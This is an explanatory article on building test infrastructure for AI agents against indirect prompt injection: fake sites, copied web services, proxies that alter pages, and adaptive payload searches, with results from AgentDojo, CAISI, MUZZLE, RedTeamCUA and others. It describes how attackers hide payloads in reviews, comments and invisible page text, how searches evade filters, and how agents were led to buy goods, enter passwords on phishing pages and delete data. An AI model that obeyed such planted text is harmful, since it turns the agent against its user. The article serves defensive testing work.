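# Building realistic attack infrastructure to test AI agents: malicious websites, documents, repositories and MCP servers

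## Agents, hostile content and the parts of a realistic test

An AI agent is a language model that can act through tools, such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line. As it works through a user's request, it reads a lot of text that the user neither wrote nor saw, including web pages, emails, shared documents, source code and the output of other programs. Some of this text comes through MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to an agent through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. Strangers can write to many of these sources, so they can plant text that makes the agent act against its user. An agent tricked in this way can do more harm than a chatbot because it can send emails and run programs.

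Companies, government institutes and academics look for this weakness with red teams, which are people or models authorized to attack a system to find its weaknesses. To test an agent, a red team builds what an attacker would build, such as a fake shop, a doctored document or a code repository with malicious content, and points the agent at it. How useful the result is depends on how closely the red team imitates a real attacker. Even with a realistic web page, the red team may still assume an attacker who knows far more than a real one would, or who gives up far sooner.

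### Why an agent can take a web page for an order

An agent works in a loop, which *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) breaks down into observing the environment, deciding what to do next and executing the chosen action. Before each decision, the software around the model combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and whatever the tools have fetched so far into one input. These sources deserve very different degrees of trust, but, as *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains, they reach the model as a single sequence of tokens (the word fragments that a model works on), and the same layers of the network process all of them. Developers can label the part that came from a web page and train the model to rank the user's words above the page's. Both measures make the model less likely to follow malicious instructions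 in the page, but neither rules it out.

Older software can keep instructions separate from data. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 essay from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the form's contents to the database separately, so that the database never treats the contents as a command. A language model has no equivalent safeguard, because it only uses its input to predict the next token. David C gives the example of a recruiter's program that asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after an old term for a privileged program that an outsider tricks into misusing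 its privileges, and he doubts that anyone will ever fix the problem completely.

The author of a web page can decide what the page says but, as *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) points out, has no authority to redefine the task of the person whose agent reads it. Indirect prompt injection means planting instructions in content the agent reads so that the agent acts against its user. It is "indirect" because the attacker doesn't reach the agent through the user's own channel. Greshake and colleagues described and named the threat in 2023. The payload is the hostile content itself, such as a planted instruction or a program that the agent is led to run, and the injection point is where the attacker puts it. A hijack occurs when the agent carries out the attacker's task.

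Planting a payload on a page does not guarantee a hijack. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) notes that the attacker cannot control when or whether an agent reads the planted text. An agent that does read it may ignore it, or begin to comply and fail.

### The parts of a test

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) treats the scenario as the basic unit of a test. In its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, each scenario pairs a legitimate user task with a malicious task placed in the data the agent reads. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public attack competition in which each scenario specified the harmless task, the injection point, the harmful action and the criteria for success. A complete test also needs a setting, a payload and something harmless to steal.

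Suppose a user gives an agent the task of comparing three hotels and recommending the cheapest one that includes breakfast. The setting is a browser, three hotel pages and a mailbox, all inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to contain the test's effects. The mailbox holds a confirmation of an earlier trip with a booking code. The code is stand-in data that the testers made up for this run, so it opens nothing and appears nowhere else. Two of the hotel pages contain no attack, but the third has a review that the testers wrote while posing as a guest. The review is the injection point, and its text, the payload, is written to make the agent find the booking code and send it to an outside address. The attacker's goal is to get the code to that address, where a test server logs every request. The judge, the part that decides whether the attack worked, checks the log for the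 code.

The agent might ignore the review, warn the user about it, or open the mailbox and find the code but not send it. It might also send the code and then deliver a sensible hotel comparison, so that the user doesn't notice anything wrong. The judge records a hijack only in this last case, though a careful tester would also record when the agent found the code but didn't send it.

*IPI-proxy* (Chen, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for testing browsing agents, uses such a separate server because measuring equipment inside the agent could change how the agent behaves, and because the server's log contains what an outside attacker would see. *AgentSecBench* (2026) uses planted secrets for the same purpose. It counts an attack as successful if the model reveals a secret, emits a telltale token or picks a forbidden action.

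Some goals do not leave such a clear trace. Dziemian and colleagues tested whether an attack could stay hidden from the user, so most of their scenarios had two judges. One, a program, compared the agent's actions with the forbidden one. The other scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as concealment, and the reply had to score above 7 on each. They took that threshold from earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data, so the cutoff for a hidden attack is partly a convention.

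Judges of this second kind make mistakes, which may not cancel out. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) works through a case in which two systems each actually fail half the time and a judge is 80% accurate on both. Because the judge errs in different directions on the two systems, the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%. The paper is about jailbreaking, in which users talk a model into answering harmful requests, but the same arithmetic applies to tests of agents.

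Testers should also check whether the agent completed the user's task. An agent that stops calling tools or quits early will resist nearly every attack but be useless, a problem that *RAISED* (2026) warns about. In the hotel case, testers should check whether the agent recommended the right hotel. They should also run the scenario with a harmless review in place of the hostile one, to see how the agent behaves without an attack.

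### Counting successes

The attack success rate is either the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal or the share of scenarios in which the attacker does so at least once. The two can differ widely. Suppose testers run four scenarios ten times each, and the attack works three times in the hotel scenario, once in a second scenario and never in the other two. The success rate is then 10% by attempt (four of forty) and 50% by scenario (two of four).

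Published results show wider gaps between the share of attempts that succeed and the share of scenarios in which at least one does. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes an automated attacker that made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. The attacker succeeded in 0.56% of attempts and in 13 of the 40 scenarios. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded in 0.5% of attempts and in 13 of 37 scenarios.

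If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of an attack that works 1% of the time, which has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. They chose 392 because Huang and colleagues had sampled that many responses per request for their own jailbreaking method but only one for a rival method, and reported success rates of 89% and 31% respectively. Much of a lead like this can come from the difference in the number of attempts.

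However, the formula cannot be used to convert one published rate into the other. If every attempt on Claude Opus 5 had the same 0.56% chance of success, 200 attempts per scenario should have broken about 27 of the 40 scenarios. They broke only 13, so the successes must have been concentrated in a minority of weak scenarios. The two rates can also move in opposite directions. When Anthropic switched on an extra filter for another model, Claude Mythos 5, the rate per attempt fell slightly, from 0.45% to 0.41%, while the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. With so few successes, this divergence is probably due to chance, but anyone who saw only one of the two measures would draw a wrong, or at least hasty, conclusion about the filter.

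### Five things to copy

A test can copy or approximate the setting, the attacker's reach, skill and persistence, and the deployed product with its defenses. These vary independently, and few tests are faithful on all of them. The threat model is the set of assumptions the tester makes about what the attacker knows, controls and wants.

Tests in simulated settings need few resources and are easy to repeat. AgentDojo, the public framework that CAISI used, imitates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. But many companies restrict their agents to a list of approved websites. Chen and colleagues observe that such an agent cannot visit a mock page on a tester's domain unless somebody loosens the restriction, which spoils the test. Their toolkit intercepts real pages from approved sites and inserts the payload before the pages reach the agent, leaving the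 sites themselves unchanged.

An attacker's reach is the content an outsider could actually edit. A hotel guest can write a review and a stranger can send an email, but neither can rewrite the agent's standing instructions or the rest of the user's mailbox. Chen and colleagues list comment fields, wiki pages and third-party widgets as places where attackers can insert content on trusted sites. Some earlier researchers let the attacker change anything in the agent's environment, which *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes as useful for stress-testing defenses but unrealistic as a model of real attacks. Even a test in a realistic setting can give the attacker unrealistic reach, because a tool that rewrites live pages in transit can put text in parts of a page that no commenter could edit.

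Skill covers both the attacker's craft and the information the attacker has. A static attack is a fixed payload written without testing it on the target system. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the payload against that system until it works or the budget runs out. The difference can be very large, as in CAISI's exercise, where the success rate rose from 11% with the best existing attack to 81% with the best new one. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) classifies attackers by information, separating those who have the model's weights from those who can only query it, and those who know the user's exact task from those who must write a payload for any task. A guest who knows that the mailbox contains a booking code, for example, has a much easier job than one who has to guess.

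Dziemian and colleagues showed their contestants the whole preceding conversation and the exact action to provoke. Real attackers seldom know so much, so Dziemian and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound on what an attack can achieve in a single exchange. That is reasonable for the information attackers have, but less convincing for their skill and time, because successes against every model kept accumulating at a roughly steady rate as the attempts went on.

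The number of tries a test gives the attacker should depend on which kind of attacker it simulates. Because models vary their output, the same payload can fail now and work later. CAISI repeated five attacks 25 times each, and average success rose from 57% on one try to 80%. A payload on a public page can work on any agent that visits, with no further work by its author. But when someone attacks a single company, repeated failures raise the chance of detection, as Anthropic notes about its own 200-attempt tests.

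Finally, the model is only one component of the product people use. Anthropic's filters check tool results before the model acts on them. In the coding test, they cut the success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 5 from 0.56% to 0.18% of attempts and the number of broken scenarios from 13 to 4. The quality of the defenses matters more than their presence. In Anthropic's earlier browser tests of Claude Opus 4.5, an adaptive attacker succeeded in 8.0% of attempts against the model alone, which is the rate developers face if they build on it without safeguards. The old safeguards lowered that rate to 7.6%, and the improved ones lowered it to 1.4%.

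### Adversary emulation

In conventional computer security, testers decide what to copy through adversary emulation, which means reproducing the documented behavior of real attackers in an authorized test. MITRE (2021), an American nonprofit that maintains the ATT&CK catalogue of attackers' techniques, sets out five steps. Testers choose a group that threatens their organization and gather intelligence on it, extract the techniques the group has used, arrange them in the order in which the group operates, find or build tools that reproduce them, and carry out the operation against their own network.

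Running a list of known attacks is a different exercise, which MITRE recommends to beginners. A short script performs one technique, and the defenders check whether their alarm goes off. This is a quick way to find broken alarms, but it can make the defense look better than it is. In MITRE's example, defenders write an alarm that looks for a well-known password-stealing program by name, and the red team gets past it by renaming the file. Full emulation plans, such as those in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Adversary Emulation Library* (2020), follow one group of attackers from its first entry into a network to the theft of data.

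MITRE's *Adversary Emulation Plans* require emulators to stick to the group's known behavior but not to replay every command. Emulators need this latitude partly because public reports describe attackers' malware and methods of entry at length but seldom explain how attackers string their techniques together. MITRE's staff filled that gap from general red-team experience, so even a faithful emulation contains some guesswork.

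For agents, the closest thing to a list of known attacks is a library of payloads, such as the 820 strings Chen and colleagues compiled from six published research collections. Running all of them against the hotel-comparing agent would show whether it withstands wordings that researchers, contestants and players of an online game have already tried. To emulate an adversary, the red team would start with what a documented fraudster steals, which pages he can write on and how long he keeps trying. It would then rewrite the review as often as he would.

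## The US and UK government exercise: one test, two strengths of attacker

In January 2025 the US institute now called CAISI worked with the UK AI Security Institute to measure how much tailoring payloads to a model matters. It attacked one model in one simulated office, first with payloads that anyone could download and then with payloads its red teamers had developed for that model. The office, most of the tasks and the weaker, downloadable payloads came from AgentDojo.

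### AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has four environments, each a set of software objects filled with invented data. The researchers wrote this data by hand or had language models draft it and then checked the drafts. The workspace environment, for example, consists of an inbox, a calendar and a cloud drive. The agent reads and changes these objects through tools. There are 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill or counting the day's appointments, and 27 attacker goals, such as forwarding a security code to a stranger. Pairing every task with every goal in the same environment gives 629 test cases. The workspace has 40 tasks and 6 goals, so it supplies 240 of them.

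Each user task comes with a list of the tool calls needed to solve it, so the framework can put the payload in something the agent is bound to read. After the run, ordinary code checks the mailbox or bank account to see whether the attacker's goal was met. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because a payload that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

The stock attacks are four templates with a blank for the attacker's goal. Against GPT-4o, the three older templates each succeeded in fewer than 6% of cases. The fourth, which the researchers wrote themselves, imitates a message from the user and succeeded in 47.7% of cases. It addresses both the user and the model by name. Using the wrong name for the user lowered the success rate to 23.2%, while leaving out both names lowered it by only about two percentage points.

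These attacks are static, and Debenedetti and colleagues meant them as a starting point. They warned that it is extremely easy to build a defense that stops any particular attack, and designed the framework so that others could add adaptive ones. But the whole set cost only about $35 to run against GPT-4o and came with a ready-made attacker, which made it tempting to use as it was. Two years later, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *AutoDojo* that most developers of defenses still tested them against fixed, handwritten payloads like these.

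### From 11% to 81%

CAISI, then called the U.S. AI Safety Institute, targeted the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that had best resisted AgentDojo's attacks. Its staff first spent several days repairing AgentDojo. The official record of the resulting code, *AgentDojo-Inspect*, lists bug fixes, the removal of some low-quality tasks and a connection to Inspect, the UK institute's testing software.

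The best stock attack then succeeded 11% of the time. The new version of the model was also significantly more robust to known attacks than its predecessor, so a tester who stopped here would have reported a favorable result.

Red teamers from the two institutes next developed new attacks on a random subset of the workspace's user tasks. They tested these attacks on other user tasks they had held back, because a payload might exploit a quirk of the practice tasks and fail elsewhere. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time on the held-back tasks. The model and the simulated office had not changed, so the 70-point difference was due to the attacker.

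The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which they weren't designed for. CAISI concluded that real attackers may succeed without detailed information about the setting. That seems right, but the model was the same throughout. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, payloads also worked on new tasks and in unfamiliar settings, but those optimized on small open models failed against GPT-5. Attackers apparently need access to the victim's model more than they need to see the victim's mailbox, and access to a commercial model usually costs no more than a subscription.

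CAISI does not report how many hours the skilled red teamers worked or how many payloads they discarded, so it's hard to say which real criminals the 81% figure represents.

### Why the average is a poor guide

CAISI added three kinds of attacker goal to AgentDojo because it thought the existing ones left out some of the worst things an attacker could want. The first was to make the agent download and run a program from an untrusted address. To test this, CAISI gave the agent a command line on a sandboxed Linux machine that represented the user's computer. The second was mass data theft, such as sending all the user's cloud files to a stranger. The third was automated phishing, in which the agent writes a personalized email to each person the user is due to meet, with a link that supposedly leads to meeting notes. The red team frequently succeeded at all three.

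It then examined five goals more closely. The mildest was sending an innocuous email to an unknown recipient. The most elaborate was a blackmail scheme in which the agent had to email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and the sent message, and write the user a ransom note. The other three were running a malicious script, leaking a login code and phishing. On average, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time.

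That average depends on the choice of goals. If the testers had replaced the blackmail scheme with a second harmless email, the average would probably have risen, even though the agent would have been no less secure. Results for each goal are more useful to someone deciding what to fix. The malicious script combined a high success rate with severe consequences, since an attacker who can run code on a machine can go on to a conventional break-in. Large-scale theft of files succeeded less often, but one success could harm a company more than a thousand stray emails would.

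A low success rate on a multi-step goal can also obscure partial successes. One of AgentDojo's travel goals requires the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal information to the attacker. The full attack succeeded in 0% of cases against GPT-4o, but Debenedetti and colleagues noticed that the agent often did one of the two. An attacker who wanted only the personal data would count any run that emailed it as a success. They also found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because weaker ones failed to carry out the attacker's task even after accepting it.

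### Twenty-five tries

All these rates are based on one attempt per scenario. When CAISI gave each of the five attacks 25 attempts, the average rate rose to 80%, though this means less than it may seem to.

If every scenario had had a 57% chance of success per try, the formula for independent tries, 1 − (1 − p)^k, would put the chance of all 25 tries failing at 0.43^25, or less than one in a billion. Average success would have been practically 100%. As in Anthropic's coding tests, the odds must have differed greatly between scenarios, so the right calculation applies the formula to each scenario with its own p and averages the results. For example, four goals with a 71% chance each and a fifth with no chance would give 57% on the first try and 80% after 25. CAISI's actual results were less tidy, but they must have included a sizable group of scenarios where the attack almost never worked,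 because even a 3% chance per try gives slightly better than even odds of a success within 25.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) works out the general case, using data from mathematics problems and jailbreaks. On each task, the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially with the number of tries. The average over tasks can improve much more slowly, because once the easy tasks are broken, only the hard ones remain. If the density of tasks with single-try success probability p behaves like p^(b−1) near zero, the share of tasks still unbroken after k tries shrinks roughly like k^(−b) when k is large. With b = 0.3, doubling the number of tries breaks only about a fifth of the remaining tasks.

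Later models show the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives rates from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without safeguards, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes figures for GPT-5.6 Sol. The table's fourth column applies the formula as if all scenarios were equally hard.

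| Model under attack | Success on one try | Number of tries | Expected with equal odds | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 57% | 25 | almost 100% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |

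For Claude Opus 4.5, the formula is nearly right at ten tries but badly wrong at a hundred, so a tester who wants to know what a hundred tries would achieve has to run all hundred.

The attempts must also differ from one another. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of repeated jailbreaking, describes a setup in which the attack's wording and the model's random seed were fixed, so a hundred attempts differed only because of small irregularities in how the servers batched requests. Its remedy is to report how many distinct responses the attempts produced.

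The rows of the table come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the models, all of which now have successors. Resistance to attack has improved. By July 2026, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 only 2.0% of the time within 15 tries, according to figures that Schneier on Security quotes.

### Twelve defenses and an attacker who had read about them

CAISI had tested one model without added defenses. A good filter or special training might still have stopped the stronger attacker too, and many published defenses had reported attack success rates near zero. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve of these defenses, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks, using whatever attack looked most promising for each. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

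All their methods follow the same loop of proposing a payload, scoring the result, keeping the best and revising. In the automated search they used on AgentDojo, one language model wrote new payloads after seeing earlier ones with their scores, and a second model graded how far each had got, from 1 to 10. The search needs these grades because a plain "failed" wouldn't show which payloads came closer to working. It could query the target up to 800 times per scenario but seldom needed that many. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defense, the median successful search took 13 queries.

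The next table shows the share of 80 AgentDojo scenarios in which the attack succeeded, first with the stock attack and then with the search. Spotlighting marks text that comes from tools and adds an instruction to the model not to obey it. PIGuard is a classifier that screens the text for instructions. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and flags an attack if the agent still takes the same actions.

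| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro: stock attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | GPT-5 Mini: stock attack | GPT-5 Mini: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

On GPT-5 Mini, the stock attack failed every time with no defense installed, so even a useless product would have earned a perfect score. Under the search, Spotlighting and PIGuard lowered the attack's success rate on that model considerably. PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary user tasks the agent completed, from 74% to 39% with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

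Attacks succeed more often when the attacker knows the defense. Against MELON on another model, Llama 3.3 70B, the search reached a 76% success rate without any information about the defense. When Nasr and colleagues supplied a full description of MELON, the search soon found payloads that did not activate during the second run, and the success rate rose to 95%.

They also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attacked, at least one person succeeded on every one, while the search succeeded on 69%. The comparison slightly favors the humans because it sets the pooled results of hundreds of people against a single run of a program. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded on 75%, and two others who tried them all did worse than the search.

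### How strong an attacker is fair?

The contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked, and the search received the detectors' own confidence scores. A company might object that no criminal gets these conditions. Nasr and colleagues answer that security researchers conventionally assume an attacker who knows the system and has ample computing power, because they want to learn whether a defense works, not how long it takes to break. A defense that can be broken in a day on rented hardware offers little protection. I find this argument convincing for judging a defense offered as a general solution, but less so for estimating what will happen to a particular company next month.

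Ma and colleagues tested a much weaker adaptive attacker. It does not know which defense is installed or what the user will ask. It learns only how often a payload succeeds, which a thief can measure by counting incoming payments, and it gets six rounds of revision. With GPT-4o-mini, this raised the success rate against PIGuard from 0% to 28%, and against another filter, DataFilter, from 12.6% to 33.4%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate against PIGuard rose only to 4.6%. So adaptive attacks still outperform static ones when the attacker is this limited, but by how much depends heavily on the model.

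The attack's success also depends on how the user words the request. When the request specified the action and all its details, the adaptive attack beat PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini in 17.3% of cases. When the user left the choice of action to the content, for instance by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list, it succeeded in 54.2%. A payload on a to-do list can look like another task, which makes it hard to detect for a filter that searches for suspicious commands.

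Some defenses held up better, such as CaMeL, which plans the agent's actions before reading any untrusted text and tracks where each piece of data came from. Rewording the payload therefore achieves little. Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective of the ten defenses they tested, but on four of the five models it also reduced the number of completed user tasks the most. Nasr and colleagues left out defenses of this type because their attack was bound to fail in most scenarios. Their result therefore applies to defenses that try to recognize hostile text or persuade the model to ignore it, and doesn't show how much restricting the agent's actions can achieve.

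Developers have begun to use adaptive tests. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tests its defense against six adaptive methods, but on only 40 cases, compared with 420 for static attacks. Known attacks are becoming less useful as a test because models increasingly resist them, which CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* calls a key challenge for benchmarking. Later tests have found stronger attackers by holding a competition with 464 participants and by training a model, GPT-Red, to attack.

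### What stayed simulated

These studies made the attacker more skilled and persistent but changed little in AgentDojo's simulated environment, whose invented data total 136 kilobytes, less than many web pages. The main exception to this was CAISI's Linux machine, where the agent could actually download and run a program, though inside a sandbox.

The exercise still gave the attacker generous access. AgentDojo places each payload where the agent will read it and sets no limit on its length or format. In the Slack environment, where attackers control much of what the tools return, the stock attack succeeded against GPT-4o in 92% of cases. The simulation also has no one to notice 25 failed attempts and block the sender.

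Other simplifications work against the attacker. AgentDojo runs a single request at a time, so an attacker cannot instruct the agent to wait for a later task that calls for more powerful tools. When the agent "visits" a website, it receives a string of text from a software object instead of loading a page, so the attacker cannot use layout, images or buttons.

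## Malicious websites: a fake shop and a sealed copy of the web

Some testers have built web pages with working buttons, forms and checkouts and opened them in an agent's browser, which AgentDojo does not do. One fake shop is enough to show that a scam can work on an agent, but to measure how often it works, testers need an environment they can reset after every run.

### A shop, a bank and a blood test

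In August 2025 Guardio, a company that sells protection against online scams, tested Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. Comet could click links, fill in forms and buy things on its own. Guardio's *Scamlexity* describes three traps.

The first was a fake shop, a passable imitation of Walmart's online store that the testers made with a single prompt to Lovable, an AI tool that builds websites. They opened it in Comet, as if the user had followed a misleading advertisement, and told the agent to buy an Apple Watch. In some runs the agent put the watch in the cart, filled in the address and credit card number stored in the browser, and completed the purchase without asking. In others it refused, or stopped and asked the user to finish the checkout. Guardio doesn't say how many runs there were or how many ended each way.

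For the second trap, the testers emailed the user from a new ProtonMail address, posing as an investment manager at Wells Fargo, and linked to a real phishing page that had been online for several days. Comet listed the email as a task from the bank, opened the link and treated the login page as genuine. It asked the user to enter their login details and helped fill in the form.

In the third, a message supposedly from the user's doctor linked to blood test results. The linked page first showed a fake CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep programs out. Comet should have left it to the user, but the page contained text, invisible to people, claiming that agents could solve this one. Comet clicked the button and downloaded a harmless file that stood in for malware.

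Only the CAPTCHA page contained instructions for the agent. The shop and the bank email were ordinary scams that Comet fell for while doing what its user wanted, so neither was a hijack in the strict sense. A filter that searches pages for planted commands would have found nothing in the shop, but checking the shop's web address would have exposed it.

These trials show that all three traps could work on Comet as it was in August 2025, but they give almost no information about how often. If the agent had bought the watch in one of five runs, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from 0.5% to 72%. Guardio also describes no control, such as the same order on the real Walmart site, so Comet may have missed the signs of fraud or may routinely have paid without asking.

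Guardio's March 2026 follow-up, *AgenticBlabbering*, used an adaptive attack. A program captured Comet's reasoning from the traffic between the browser and Perplexity's servers, and an AI agent revised a fake login page to remove whatever Comet had flagged as suspicious. The attack succeeded on the fourth version, less than four minutes after it began. Guardio describes only one run, but anyone who installs the browser can refine an attack on it in the same way.

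### A sealed copy of the web

Live websites change from day to day, so testers who want to measure a success rate often run copies of websites in a closed network. The Zoo, developed at Mozilla, is an open-source collection of such copies. An agent can move between them as it would on the real web, for instance from a forum to a code-hosting site, and testers can restore every site to its original state after a run.

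In *MUZZLE*, Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues (2026) built an automated attacker for The Zoo. They used a code-hosting site, a forum, a marketplace and a web page for administering a company database. The attacker can write anything a registered user can, such as comments, posts and messages, and can set up its own websites. It cannot change the sites' software or the victim agent, but while preparing the attack it may run its own copy of the agent and read everything that passes between that copy and its model.

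MUZZLE first runs the agent on a harmless task, such as answering an issue in a code repository, and ranks the parts of the pages where an outsider could usefully add text. It also gives the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary task to find out which steps are needed. It then places a marker in the best spot, identifies where the marker appears in the model's input, and tests payloads at that position on the model alone, which is quicker than running the whole agent. If a payload looks promising, MUZZLE puts it into the site for a full run. If that run fails, a language model reads the record to find the reason. MUZZLE then picks another spot if the agent never saw the payload, or changes the wording if the agent saw it but ignored it.

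The same language model judges whether the agent ignored the attacker's goal, adopted it or completed it. Testers can add a program that checks the site directly, for example to confirm that a repository is gone. People verified every completed attack.

Syros and colleagues report 44 completed attacks. Their figures add up to 100 searches, in 71 of which the agent adopted the attacker's goal, whether or not it completed the attack. Some models were more likely than others to stop partway. On the forum, GPT-4o adopted the goal in 12 of 15 searches but completed it in only 7, often stopping before an irreversible step. GPT-4.1 adopted the goal in 10 searches and completed it in all 10. GPT-4o also balked at direct instructions to leak a password, but in four of five searches it typed the user's name and password into a fake verification page, much as Comet had helped with the fake bank login.

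A busy copied site can show how hard it is to get a payload in front of an agent. In AgentDojo, the agent is assumed to see the payload. New posts on the copied forum soon dropped out of view and the agent never read them, so replies to existing posts worked better. Linked sites also make possible attacks that a single site does not. In two of five searches, a reply to a marketplace listing led the agent to log in to the database with stored credentials and delete the orders table.

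The copies lack the moderators, spam filters and fraud checks that an attacker might meet on a real site. The agents had no dedicated defenses against injection and ran on models that are now old. Each search is also slow. A representative search on the forum took about fifteen minutes, and over a third of that time was spent starting and restoring the sites.

### From the web page to the user's computer

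Some agents operate a whole desktop as well as a browser, so a malicious comment on a forum can lead them to delete files on the user's computer. To test for this, *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) combines a virtual Linux computer with copies of three web services: a file-sharing site, a forum like Reddit and a chat program like Slack. In its 864 test cases, the user wants to install software, change a setting or set up a project using advice found online.

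The attacker can add text only where the sites accept it from ordinary users, in forum comments, chat messages and shared files. The attacker can't see the user's request and has to guess what a reader of that page is likely to want. The test cases assume the guess is right. All payloads follow one handwritten template. After each run, scripts check the computer and the sites to see whether the attack succeeded, and a language model judges whether the agent attempted it. Each case is run three times, and the attack counts as successful if it succeeds at least once.

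In preliminary trials, GPT-4o often failed to find the page with the payload, which made it look safer than it was. Liao and colleagues therefore started most tests on that page. GPT-4o then attempted the attacker's task in 92.5% of cases and completed it in 66.2%. OpenAI's agent Operator completed it in 7.6%, largely because it asked for permission before risky steps, and Liao and colleagues counted an attack as blocked if Operator asked for permission during it. When a simulated user approved every request, the rate rose to 30.9%.

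Starting an agent on the page that contains the attack shows whether it falls for the attack, regardless of how well it navigates, but exaggerates the danger to a real user. When Liao and colleagues also ran 50 cases from the beginning of the task, the attack success rate against Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 100% to 50%. They had chosen these cases because earlier attacks on them had worked best. The paper's most alarming figure, 83% against Claude Opus 4.5, comes from the same selection, so it is weak evidence about the average web page.

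### Real pages, altered on the way

Testers can use IPI-proxy, the toolkit by Chen and colleagues, on agents that may visit only approved sites, because it alters real pages in transit. The tester chooses the payload, one of six positions for it in the page and one of three ways to blend it in, and can test the combinations systematically. It also works with programs that fetch pages without displaying them.

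The tester has to rule out positions that no outsider could write to. The server used for judging detects stolen data that the agent sends to it, but it would not detect that an agent had deleted a file or changed a setting. Testers also can't restore a live site to its earlier state, so the same test may give a different result a week later. Anything the agent does on the site has real effects. Chen and colleagues present a design but report no success rates.

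An agent may also notice the alteration. In *Framework for Real-World OpenClaw Security Evaluation*, Zhao and Cui (2026) changed live pages before they reached OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. When they replaced the BBC's homepage with invented news, GPT-5-mini summarized it as genuine, while GPT-5.4 reported that this was not the normal homepage and suggested that a proxy might have rewritten it. Zhao and Cui describe only a few cases, and replacing a whole page is much cruder than inserting a comment. Still, a low attack success rate in such a test could partly reflect the model detecting signs of network tampering.

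### Starting the attacker's task and finishing it

MUZZLE and RedTeamCUA both count attempts separately from successes. An earlier benchmark, *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), had shown that this distinction is important. It planted fixed, handwritten payloads in issues and posts on copies of Reddit and the code-hosting site GitLab. The attacker had 21 goals, such as deleting a project or changing the user's email address. Agents started on the attacker's task in 16 to 86% of cases but achieved the goal in only 0 to 17%, a gap that Evtimov and colleagues called "security by incompetence". With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agents started in half the cases and finished in 3.6%.

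Some of the failures were due to the test. In one user task, the agent had to post a set comment on an issue. The payload was in the issue, which the agent didn't need to read. *WASP*'s default issue title was also conspicuous and unrelated to the payload. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) fixes both problems by making the correct comment depend on what the issue says and giving the issue a title that fits the payload.

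*ceLLMate* (2025) raises a different objection, that attacks which so rarely succeed cannot show whether a defense works. Its own test skips persuasion and uses a script to play an agent that the attacker already controls, to see whether the browser's restrictions stop it. They blocked all 12 GitLab attacks. This is a sound way to test restrictions on what an agent can do, but it does not measure how often an agent would be hijacked.

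Stronger payloads also narrowed the gap between how often agents started an attacker's task and how often they finished it. Syros and colleagues ran *WASP*'s template and their own MUZZLE payloads ten times each on three sites. The template achieved the attacker's goal in 20% of runs, compared with 86.7% for MUZZLE's payloads. The comparison somewhat favored MUZZLE, because they had chosen goals for which it had already found a working attack.

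Better models narrowed the gap further. Liao and colleagues inspected each of the 50 cases they ran from the beginning, but they give results for only 46 of them for Claude Opus 4.5.

| Agent's model | Never reached the payload | Ignored it | Tried but failed | Recognized the attack | Completed the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
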